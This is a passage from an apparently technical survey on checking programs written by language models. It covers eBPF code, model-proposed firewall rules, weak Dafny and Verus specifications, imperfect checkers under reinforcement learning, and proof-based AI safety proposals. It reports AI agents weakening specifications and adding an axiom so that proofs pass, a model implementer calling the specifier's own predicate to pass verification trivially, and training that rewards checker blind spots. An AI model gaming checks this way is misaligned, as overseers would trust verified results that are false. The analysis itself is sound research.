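Dasu and colleagues conclude that the translations are equivalent "across all inputs", which overstates the result. The check doesn't compare the programs when a kernel function fails. It could therefore approve a Rust translation that allows a request when it can't read the filename, even though the C program would block it. The result also relies on the solver, descriptions of 56 kernel functions, and the software that runs the bytecode on unknown inputs.

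The researchers also ran ten of the translations alongside the C originals, and the outputs matched in all 1,000 trials. Nine of the ten Rust programs were slower than the originals on average, by 9% to 89%, and the other took less than half as long.

### Languages that produce only acceptable programs

A generator doesn't need to interpret the verifier's errors if it writes in a language whose programs always pass verification. Solleza and colleagues propose designing such languages for particular tasks and dividing each program between the kernel and user space. Their proposal is intended for human developers, but it would also suit a language model.

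In their example, a user writes a database query that asks for the slowest system calls. The kernel part consists of two small functions that report when each call starts and ends. A program in user space matches these reports and finds the longest delay. The query language has a limited number of basic operations, so its designers can test each operation's kernel function against the verifier in advance. They would need to repeat the tests for each kernel version.

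Kernel functions this small slow down the monitored database because they have to send every event to user space. On two test queries, the database lost about 73% of its throughput. Versions that did more of the work in the kernel reduced the loss to 1.2% and 5.3%, close to the 0.8% and 5.0% for programs written by an expert. But Solleza and colleagues put these versions together themselves, and they leave an optimizer that would do so automatically to future work.

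A query in such a language can still retrieve the wrong information, but the damage is limited because this language only lets users read from the kernel.

### Firewall rules from a model

A more restrictive approach is to let the model write data for a fixed program. Samdaliri and Yao, in *PACE*, designed a firewall in which a model responds to suspicious activity by proposing a rule, such as "drop traffic to port 22 at this address". A checker compares the rule with a list of essential services and then tests five conditions:

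- The rule doesn't block an essential service.
- It doesn't conflict with another rule.
- Every packet gets exactly one decision.
- Chains of rules that depend on each other have a limited length.
- An earlier approved set of rules exists, so the system can return to it.

An eBPF program would then look up the approved rules in a map, but Samdaliri and Yao haven't built that part. They tested the checker on 1,000 rules from ChatGPT-5, of which 963 passed. Of the 37 rejected rules, 23 failed the comparison with essential services and existing rules and 14 failed because their chains were too long, although Samdaliri and Yao attribute most of the rejections to chain length.

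They also argue that two approved sets of rules remain safe when combined, so an update doesn't require a full new check. This isn't true in general. Two sets can each be consistent but conflict when combined, for example if one allows traffic to port 22 at an address and the other blocks it with the same priority. To rule this out, they assume that combining sets preserves all five conditions, which is what they need to prove. A checker would have to compare each new rule with the existing ones.

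A rule could meet all five conditions without stopping an attack, for example by blocking a harmless outside address or leaving the attacker's connection open. The 96.3% pass rate therefore measures how often the model followed the format and avoided listed services, and is little evidence of how well the firewall would defend a machine.

### Schedulers and congestion control

In *HOWTO*, Starovoitov lists firewall rules, task scheduling and TCP congestion control among the policies that don't belong in the monolithic kernel. A task scheduler selects which program runs next on the processor, and congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. Developers can supply both as eBPF programs, so a language model could write them.

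The kernel's verifier is poorly suited to judging such policies. It can show that a scheduler uses memory safely and returns each time the kernel calls it, but a scheduler can do both and still never choose a particular task. This failure appears only over a long series of decisions, while the verifier analyses one call at a time. Similarly, a congestion controller can pass the verifier yet never slow down when the network is overloaded.

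Protection against these failures has to work after the program loads. Linux's sched_ext interface for eBPF schedulers removes a scheduler that leaves a task waiting too long and restores the built-in one, but a scheduler that only slows the machine can stay in place. For congestion control, an administrator can try a new algorithm on a few connections before using it more widely.

A language designed for a specific task can also limit what a policy may do. Solleza and colleagues suggest removing pointers from Syrup, a system for writing schedulers, so that a policy would receive a packet's header and return a destination for the work. For congestion control, a small kernel program could report measurements while the algorithm runs in user space. If a language model wrote that algorithm, the kernel program could also keep the sending rate within fixed limits, whatever the algorithm requested.

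## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification describes what somebody wanted. Suppose the request is for the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. The verifier will accept a program that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

The same specification also rejects correct programs. The repaired maximum program from the first section returns −3 on [−3, −5], which violates m ≥ 0. So the specification is too strong as well as too weak, since it forbids some right outputs while permitting wrong ones. People tend to notice when a specification is too strong, because correct programs fail the check. Weakness is harder to notice, because it makes the proof easier and everything appears to work.

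A specification can also have the wrong preconditions, the conditions a program may assume about its input. If the maximum program may assume that every entry is 0, always returning 0 satisfies even the full two-clause specification from the first section. The proof is valid, but it covers almost none of the lists the program is meant to handle.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide the claim that a program is verified into three questions:

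- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Is the proof tied to the stated specification?
- Does that specification capture the requirement?

Their examples use the maximum of a list in Dafny, where an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a method's result. In one example, a specification file correctly defines the maximum in a predicate (a named condition) called MaxCorrect, but the method has no ensures clause, so Dafny accepts it without proving anything about its result. In another, the ensures clause does require MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only a non-negative number. The proof covers only what the specification requires, so the verified program can still return 0 for [5, 3, 7].

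Vempaty and colleagues wrote an automatic check for the second question. It accepts a method if at least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only reads the text, without proving anything.

They applied it to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a language model writes Dafny and a compiler translates the result into Python. The reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises:

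| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with an ensures clause that names a defined predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination and safe array access, but nothing about their output. The example in the pipeline's prompt, whose format the model copied, probably explains this. It has no ensures clause and puts the expected results in "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of summarizing such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, rather than the pipeline itself.

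Most of the programs were right anyway, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the original tests. But only 1,270 attempts passed a larger set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed that larger set.

Vempaty and colleagues point out that their check rejects a method whose ensures clause states r = 2·x directly instead of through a named predicate, even if that is exactly what the user wanted. The check also accepts a predicate that is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of programs with meaningful proofs. The 5.3% is firmer evidence of a problem, because a method with no ensures clause specifies nothing about its result.

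Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, includes the check in its loop, so every verified component passes it. They used VCG to write Rust programs for two benchmarks, then ran hidden tests on the programs whose components were all verified. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.48%). On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a set of programming-contest tasks, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

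A test can fail even when the specification is right. The error could be in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that converts the inputs, or the test itself, and a correct program can run out of time. Vempaty and colleagues don't sort the failures by cause, so the two percentages don't measure how often specifications were wrong.

Hidden tests can also miss bad specifications. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that matched the benchmark's. For the other 781, the proof was about a different statement.

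### How well models write specifications

*OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) takes its tasks from Hyperkernel, a small operating system kernel built for verification. The model receives an English description of a system call (a program's request to the kernel) and the call's C code, which may contain planted bugs. The model must then write a formal description of how the call should change the kernel's state. The best of 12 models, Doubao-1.5-pro, succeeded on 55.10% of the 245 tasks.

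That figure is out of date. Chang and Li (2026), in *BODHI*, gave the same tasks to newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.69% without extra help. With a 519-line guide to translating Hyperkernel's C code into specifications, it scored 96.73%, failing eight tasks. The guide raised the scores of all nine models tested, by 11.0 to 31.8 percentage points.

Chang and Li based the guide on the correct specifications for the benchmark's 49 system calls, though it contains no complete solutions. The 96.73% therefore measures how well a model can apply conventions already worked out from the answers. A team verifying a new kernel would have no correct specifications to learn from. Chang and Li also ran each configuration only once, on a single kernel.

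(One of their explanations is also doubtful. Let s be the sender that a process is waiting for, where 0 means that it will accept any sender. The unaided model wrote "s = 0 or s is the current process", and the guide led it to write "if s is not 0, then s is the current process". Chang and Li call the first version too permissive, but the two are logically equivalent, so the failure must have had another cause.)

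OSVBench supplies the code, so the task is largely translation. But some of the code has planted bugs, and a model that only copied what the code does would put them in the specification. From the published totals, Claude Opus 4.6 without the guide succeeded on 79.6% of tasks with correct code and 73.5% of tasks with buggy code.

In VeriContest, the model starts from an English description alone. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, gave ten models one attempt at each of 1,006 problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of them but a correct specification for only 57.16%. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 95.43% and 27.24%. (Other papers give different totals because the benchmark has changed. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) counts 946 main problems and 1,007 in all as of September 2026.)

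Syntax errors accounted for 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications and 48.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Of the specifications without syntax errors, about 83% of GPT-5.5's were correct, compared with about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Reporting syntax errors back to the model would probably fix many of them, but it would not detect the other failed specifications, which are syntactically valid but state the wrong requirement.

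In one of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a whole verified program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. It wrote a correct binary search, but the only postcondition it gave was that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the program, and it passed every test. The specification also didn't require the list to be sorted. Binary search needs a sorted list to find the right positions, but the proof that the result has two entries doesn't depend on it.

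*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real issues from Python projects instead of exercises. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of them unaided, according to hidden tests, but about a quarter of the passing patches were still flawed. Asking the model to write a specification and verify its patch against it didn't raise the share resolved, but giving it a correct specification raised the share to 95.1%.

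Some of that gain may have come from extra information. The agents that prepared the correct specifications had seen the right patch and the hidden tests, so they could settle points that the issue left vague. Ma and colleagues did check that the specifications didn't reveal the fix.

They report that only 56% of the specifications the model wrote for itself passed an audit, and that most of the others covered only part of the required behavior. But their breakdown gives a failure rate of 51% for resolved issues and 92% for unresolved ones, so at least 51% must have failed overall and 56% can't have passed. If 85% of the issues were resolved, about 57% of the specifications failed, so 56% may be the failure rate.

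### Running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A postcondition relates an input to an output, so one can test it on examples. Xie and colleagues' tool Post2Exe turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and should return true if the output is right and false if it is wrong.

The postcondition m ≥ 0 is both too weak and too strong. It accepts the wrong output 0 for the input [5, 3, 7] and rejects the correct output −3 for the input [−3, −5].

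The correct outputs in VeriContest come from reference programs that passed the contest website's tests. The wrong ones come from programs with deliberate mistakes, or from direct changes to a correct output, such as adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. The median problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

In the task of finding a number's first and last positions in a list, [−1, −1] means that the number isn't there. The original specification defined the meaning of −1 and of positions from 0 upward but didn't rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Running the specification on that output exposed the gap, and Xie and colleagues added the missing conditions.

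Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those were too weak. The other 152 use constructs that can't run as a program, such as a condition on infinitely many values. Such constructs are more common in difficult tasks. Post2Exe failed to convert 5.3% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems, 18.0% for hard ones, and 41% for the harder problems from Codeforces, another contest site.

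Like any test, this one covers only the examples supplied. It also depends on knowing which outputs are wrong. In the binary addition task from the vericoding benchmark, both [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1, 0] are acceptable answers to 3 + 1. If the reference program returns the first, automatically appending a 0 produces the second, which is then mislabeled as wrong. A good postcondition would fail the test because it accepts both.

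### Changing the program to see whether the proof notices

Another test damages the program but leaves the specification unchanged. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be too weak to rule out the damage. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that creates altered versions of Dafny programs, called mutants, by making small changes such as replacing one operator with another or deleting a statement.

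One of their examples is a program that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. When they deleted the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returned an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it. The specification should also have required every element in both arrays to be in the result.

Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. Dafny used the specifications to reject an average of 82% of each program's mutants. The researchers examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand, all from methods with postconditions. Of these, 77 revealed five weak specifications, 157 behaved like the original program, and 50 were unclear. The manual review took one person eight hours, or about an hour and a half for each weak specification.

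The main difficulty is that some mutants behave like the original. In the maximum program, changing "if a[i] > m" to "if a[i] ≥ m" doesn't affect the result, so even a perfect specification has to accept the change. No general procedure can identify all such mutants, so someone has to inspect the mutants that the specification accepts.

A rejected mutant is also limited evidence that the postcondition is strong enough, because verification may fail at a loop invariant instead. Suppose the maximum program keeps its full invariant, but its postcondition requires only that m be one of the entries. Reversing the comparison makes the program return the minimum, which satisfies that postcondition. Dafny rejects the mutant because the invariant no longer holds, so the test doesn't reveal that the postcondition is too weak.

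When the task is to fix a known bug, the old program already serves as a mutant. Ma and colleagues require the old code to fail verification against the new specification, which shows that the specification excludes at least that bug. They also ask language models to write incorrect programs that still satisfy the specification. This can expose larger gaps than changing one operator, but failing to find such a program doesn't prove that none exists.

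None of these changes help if the program and the specification are based on the same misunderstanding, for example if both describe the minimum of a list when the user wanted the maximum.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted specification already exists, a verifier can compare a new one with it on all inputs. For preconditions, Xie and colleagues do this in two steps. Let P be the reference precondition and Q the model's. They try to prove that

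- every input that satisfies P satisfies Q, and
- every input that satisfies Q satisfies P.

For example, if n is the length of a list, "n ≥ 1" and "n > 0" pass both steps. If Q omits the requirement that a list be sorted, the second step fails, and any unsorted list is a counterexample.

GPT-5.5 writes these proofs and Verus checks them, so a mistake by the model can't make two different preconditions appear equivalent. If five rounds of repair don't produce a valid proof, a person compares the preconditions. Postconditions are harder to compare. Xie and colleagues decided that current models couldn't reliably prove them equivalent, so they use Post2Exe instead.

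Equivalence can be stricter than the user needs. If the reference covers lists of up to 100,000 entries, a model's specification that covers lists of any length guarantees more than the task requires, but its precondition still fails the comparison. Some of the 781 mismatches in VCG's results may be harmless differences of this kind.

The larger limitation is that somebody must already have a correct reference. This is realistic for benchmarks and for translating an existing program, as long as the old program's bugs are acceptable. For a new program, someone who already had a trusted formal specification wouldn't need the model to write one.

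### Giving the two jobs to different authors

Without a reference, one can compare what two authors write separately from the same request. This is useful only if the authors are independent. In the earlier port-number example they were not, because GPT-4 wrote both the program and its conditions.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this with 96 documents describing who may take part in a clinical trial. One model, the specifier, turned the numerical criteria into a Dafny predicate. Another, the implementer, read the original text and wrote a method to decide who is eligible. It saw the names and types of the specifier's variables but not the limits placed on them. Dafny then checked whether the predicate and the method always gave the same answer.

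In an earlier version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. These passes provided almost no evidence, because the models had no chance to interpret the text differently.

When each model read the text for itself, agreement was much lower:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% |
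| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% |

In one case in the last row, the implementer called the specifier's predicate and returned its answer. Such a program always verifies, because the check compares the predicate with itself. Removing that case lowers the agreement to 13.2%.

The experiment doesn't show how often either model was right, because nobody had written correct answers to compare with. Agreement was highest when one model filled both roles, but two copies of a model may misread a sentence in the same way. Maji also told the specifier to follow the wording literally but let the implementer infer limits that the text only implied, so some disagreements may come from the instructions rather than from misreadings.

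Disagreement between two formal versions of a specification is more informative than agreement. If a trial is open to people "over 18", one author might write age > 18 and the other age ≥ 18. A verifier comparing them would return the counterexample age = 18, and someone can then ask the trial's organizers whether 18-year-olds are eligible. Nobody has to read either formal version to ask or answer that question.

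### Reading the specification

Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what people want, because the intention exists only in informal language. A proof can compare one formal statement with another, but it can't compare the first formal statement with the informal intention, so somebody eventually has to do that.

Reviewing the specification instead of the code is most attractive when the specification is much shorter, as with the theorem about xv6. It saves less reading for small programs. The median VeriContest problem has 26 lines of specification and 33 lines of code.

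Short specifications can still be hard to judge. In one VeriContest task, a program is given the numbers of tomato and cheese slices and must return how many burgers of each of two sizes would use them all up, or an empty list if this is impossible. The original specification stated that if the result has two entries, a solution exists. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy this. The corrected version states that the result has two entries if and only if a solution exists. The two reviewers initially disagreed about whether the original was acceptable.

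Expert review can miss many specification errors. At least two experts reviewed each VeriContest problem, spending about seven minutes on it. Their review of the first drafts led to 45 corrections, but Post2Exe then exposed 60 weak postconditions they had missed. Altogether, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark, and they don't claim to have found every error.

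A language model can help with review but has similar limits. Bursuc and colleagues used one to compare each translated specification with its original and catch cases where a real condition had become "true", but some specifications with trivial solutions still got through.

Disagreement between reviewers was a good sign that a specification needed a closer look. The reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert, and 10 of those 21 proved too weak, compared with 3 of the 131 on which they agreed. They also disagreed about 13 of the 1,006 preconditions, and all 13 needed correction.

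## What a checker guarantees when the generator learns

Once people have settled on a specification φ, a sound checker can enforce it on programs from a generator they don't trust, because

for every program P, if the checker accepts P, then P satisfies φ.

The guarantee covers every possible program, so it doesn't depend on who or what wrote P. Any program the checker accepts will satisfy φ, whether it came from a skilled programmer, a random search or a language model with aims of its own. A better generator will get more programs accepted, but the guarantee for each one is the same.

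The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The checker is sound for φ as somebody actually built it, bugs included.
- The assumptions about the processor, the compiler and the functions the program calls are true.
- The machine runs the program that the checker accepted, not another version.
- The generator can't change the checker or φ.

If an assumption is false, a program proved to satisfy φ can still violate it when it runs. The original proofs about xv6's disk driver, for example, were valid only for a disk that handled requests in order. The agents in that project also broke the last condition when they weakened specifications and added an axiom. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would let an AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. They would keep people in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

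The guarantee also covers only what passes through the checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes designs in which a verifier must approve any output before it can affect the world. If a model can also send emails, checking its programs doesn't limit what it writes in the emails.

### When the checker accepts some wrong programs

If the checker is unsound, the trustworthiness of an accepted program depends on the generator. Call a candidate correct if it satisfies φ and wrong if it doesn't. Let

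- q be the share of candidates that are correct,
- α be the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, and
- β be the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

Of all candidates, a share qα are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − q)β are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is therefore

(1 − q)β / (qα + (1 − q)β).

Suppose the checker accepts a correct program with probability α = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability β = 0.001, and the generator produces 100,000 candidates. If one candidate in ten is correct, 9,000 correct programs and 90 wrong ones pass, so about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only one in a thousand is correct, 90 correct programs and about 100 wrong ones pass, so about 53% of the accepted programs are wrong.

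| Correct candidates | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91.7% |

The checker's error rates are the same in every row. When one candidate in 1,000 is correct, β would have to fall to about one in 110,000 to bring the share of wrong programs back down to 1%.

False rejections also make accepted programs less trustworthy. If one candidate in ten is correct and α falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 1% to about 8%, because the checker accepts fewer correct programs but just as many wrong ones.

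If β = 0, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is zero, however rarely the generator is right. A generator that is correct once in a million attempts is slow, but its accepted programs are as trustworthy as those from any other generator.

β is the share of a generator's wrong programs that the checker accepts. It is not the chance that a particular wrong program is accepted, because a verifier usually gives the same program the same verdict every time. A generator that makes different mistakes can therefore have a different β.

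### Trying until something passes

A system can keep generating candidates until the checker accepts one. If the attempts are independent and the three rates stay fixed, a program accepted on the thousandth attempt is just as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first.

More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something. With one correct candidate in 1,000 and the same α and β, the chance of acceptance is 0.19% for a single attempt and 85% for a thousand attempts. The chance of ending up with a wrong program rises from 0.1% to about 45%.

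In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether weak language models can match stronger ones by retrying until a program passes a checker. They used the original unit tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and larger sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. A weak model can't catch up, however many times it retries, if its passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts. Several of the models they tested couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

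Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that these models understand the tasks less well. Under the formula, a lower q is enough to cause this pattern, even if wrong programs from weak and strong models are equally likely to pass. The models are now old, so their individual results are mainly of historical interest, but the limit applies to any checker that accepts some wrong programs.

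In the experiments, the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. This happened because the tasks differed in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues describe a simplified model based on the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of candidates correct, and the other 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers give the following results:

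| Attempt | Hard tasks, as a share of those still without an accepted program | Wrong programs, as a share of those accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

On each attempt, about 4% of accepted programs are wrong for easy tasks and about 63% for hard tasks. The overall share of wrong programs rises with later attempts because the easy tasks drop out early. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is barely worth making and the third isn't, even if attempts took no time or compute.

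Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception because a correct one never accepts an invalid proof, so the only downside of extra attempts is the time and computing power they use. The checker might still reject every correct solution to some task, though they were unsure whether this happens in practice. Retrying the same program doesn't help. The Linux verifier would reject the program with the two stack traces every time, so a generator would have to try a different design.

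### When acceptance becomes the reward

Training changes the generator, so it can also change β. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many answers, a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They assume that every correct answer has the same chance α of a reward and every wrong answer the same chance β. The average reward is then

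β + (α − β)q.

If α is greater than β, the average reward rises with q, so the model with the highest average reward is also correct most often. Constant error rates then shrink the reward gap between models but don't change their ranking.

Cai, Wang and colleagues derive two corrections for such errors, arguing that uncorrected rewards bias the training. Under their assumptions, the bias affects only the average size of each training step, not its direction. The corrections still improved results on math problems for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, perhaps because practical training methods use small samples and rescale the rewards.

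Real checkers don't make mistakes at a constant rate. Cai, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing findings that superficial features of a wrong answer can make a language-model judge accept it. They also simulated errors that varied from answer to answer, and report that the corrections still helped. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains for a long time against a checker with a consistent blind spot.

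Suppose the checker always gives the same program the same verdict, and the earlier generator, which had one correct candidate in 1,000, is trained to propose only the programs that the checker accepted, in the same proportions as before. Every candidate now passes, but 53% of them are still wrong. Because all of those wrong programs pass, β has risen from 0.001 to 1, although the checker hasn't changed. The acceptance rate has risen from 0.19% to 100%, and anyone who looked only at that rate might think the training had been a complete success.

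Further training could make the share of wrong programs even larger. The reward is the same for every program that passes, so it does not favor correct programs over wrong ones. A single blind spot in the checker may let the same kind of mistake pass on many tasks, whereas a correct program usually solves only one. Training would then reward that mistake repeatedly, and the model might start making it on tasks it could have solved. If a task is too hard for the model to solve, the only programs rewarded are wrong ones that the checker accepts.

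A low β measured before training is therefore weak evidence about β afterward. But if β is zero because the checker is sound, training can't raise it, since the checker accepts no wrong programs for the generator to find.

Ordinary testing can't establish that a checker is sound, as the bugs in BCF's proof checker showed. Training a model to get certificates accepted would have rewarded any false certificate that those bugs let through. This is a strong reason to verify the proof checker itself, as Keel's developers did.

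If a sound checker isn't available, developers can keep some tests out of training and use them to estimate how many accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have detected the wrong programs in their study if they had used the same tests to select programs and to judge them. If developers repeatedly use the held-out tests to choose between models, the tests become part of the selection and lose some of their value.

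False rejections also affect training, because the model gets no reward for a correct answer that the checker rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the math answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. (The share of correct answers that were rejected may be different, because it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted.) They estimate the rate of false rejections during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

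A model trained on the Linux kernel verifier's verdicts should learn to write programs that the verifier can analyze, so it would waste fewer attempts. It might also avoid good designs that the verifier can't analyze.

Training can go wrong even with a perfect proof checker if a model writes the statements to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a training loop in which one language model translates mathematical texts into formal statements and another searches for proofs. Both learn from the proofs the checker accepts. A translation counts as correct if its statement has a proof and is useful for proving other statements, as the original was. But the proof shows only that the statement is true. A translation that leaves out the difficult part of a theorem may be easier to prove, so the training relies on the usefulness test to reject it.

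### Choosing among correct programs

A sound checker restricts the generator to programs that satisfy φ, but the generator can still choose among them. Suppose φ requires a program to sort loan applications by date and doesn't mention ties. If ten applications have the same date, the program can put them in any of 3,628,800 orders. A program that always listed one company's applications first among those with the same date would satisfy φ.

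A clause requiring tied applications to stay in the order they arrived would prevent this, but the program could still differ in other ways, such as how long it takes or what it reveals about the applicants. A sound checker guarantees those properties only if φ states or implies them.

Training can make these omissions more harmful if it rewards something besides acceptance. In the monitoring tool bashreadline, for example, clearing the unused bytes of each record takes extra instructions. If φ doesn't forbid leaking those bytes and training rewards speed, the leaky version has an advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the specified property further. However, a separate reward for speed would still favor the leaky version.

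A specification for individual programs also doesn't limit what several programs do together. If each program is allowed up to 10 megabytes of memory, 100 accepted programs can together use a gigabyte. Someone has to specify and enforce a limit on the total separately.

### The case for building AI safety on proof

Proofs are attractive for controlling AI because even a very intelligent system can't find a valid proof of a false statement. The proof checker can also be simple. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a 300-line Python program that checks proofs written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, in time proportional to their length. People could therefore accept an AI system's proofs without knowing whether it shares their aims.

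Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proof-carrying code from small kernel programs to the computers that run advanced AI. The hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet their specifications. They suggest starting with well-defined problems, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

They also argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. They reason that, because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate the safety property, and a capable adversary may find it.

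If an exactly described finite machine is safe, a proof can in principle show this by working through every possible state. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states, so such a proof would be far too long to write down. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe, although people may need a proof to be certain.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes what the AI system's outputs would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. These approaches don't depend on how developers produced the system, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

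One of their examples is translating C programs into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to be equivalent to the C original and rules out certain security flaws. The world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Heimdall later did much of this for eBPF programs.

Another proposal is to have an AI system replace old software with verified versions, inferring the specification from the old code. Such a specification could preserve the old code's bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the AI system work out the specification with the people involved, who would need to notice any mistakes in it.

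In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI couldn't yet verify code automatically at the level they needed, but hoped it soon could. The agents' proofs about xv6 partly support that hope, though two experts had to guide the work.

Checking the programs an AI system writes is much easier than verifying the AI system itself. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They therefore expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary, verified code. They argue that this code needn't be slower, because the great advantage of neural networks is in learning algorithms rather than running them. But they concede that an AI system may need human-level intelligence to convert its own knowledge into code, which would make the method available only after the dangerous systems exist. They propose instead that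 a second AI system extract the algorithms from the first one's network.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. It also argues that verified software couldn't compete with generally capable AI if people had to choose between them. This objection applies to replacing AI systems with verified code, not to checking the code those systems write.

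### Proofs about programs and proofs about the world

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out sound checkers, because a checker can reject any program that comes without a valid proof. The same reasoning applies to some objections based on computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI system never acts unsafely. This doesn't imply that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences, though *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, notes that popular accounts took it that way.

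Others doubt that proofs would hold in the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. The objection is weak for ordinary programs, because a new theory of physics is unlikely to change how existing computers do arithmetic. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that current theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate.

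The same 2020 work suggests that proving anything significant about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. The xv6 proofs are some evidence against this, but xv6 is small, so they don't settle what is possible for much larger systems.

The strongest objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, which may be wrong or incomplete. Engineers formally checked part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. This could rule out design errors for all permitted inputs, but not a defective transistor, and it couldn't guarantee a safe landing.

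A verifier can prove that a program controlling a DNA synthesizer never produces a sequence on a given list, because this is a property of the program's output. Dalrymple and colleagues include synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens among the easier, near-term goals. They also propose a system that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease, which checking the program can't supply. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

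Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the uncertainty of the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a program is safe for n steps according to the model, then the program should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the program controls a machine by acting ten times a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 96% after an hour and 42% after a day. The real probability may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't always cause harm. ε has to come from evidence about the world, so this part of the guarantee depends on measurement and judgment.

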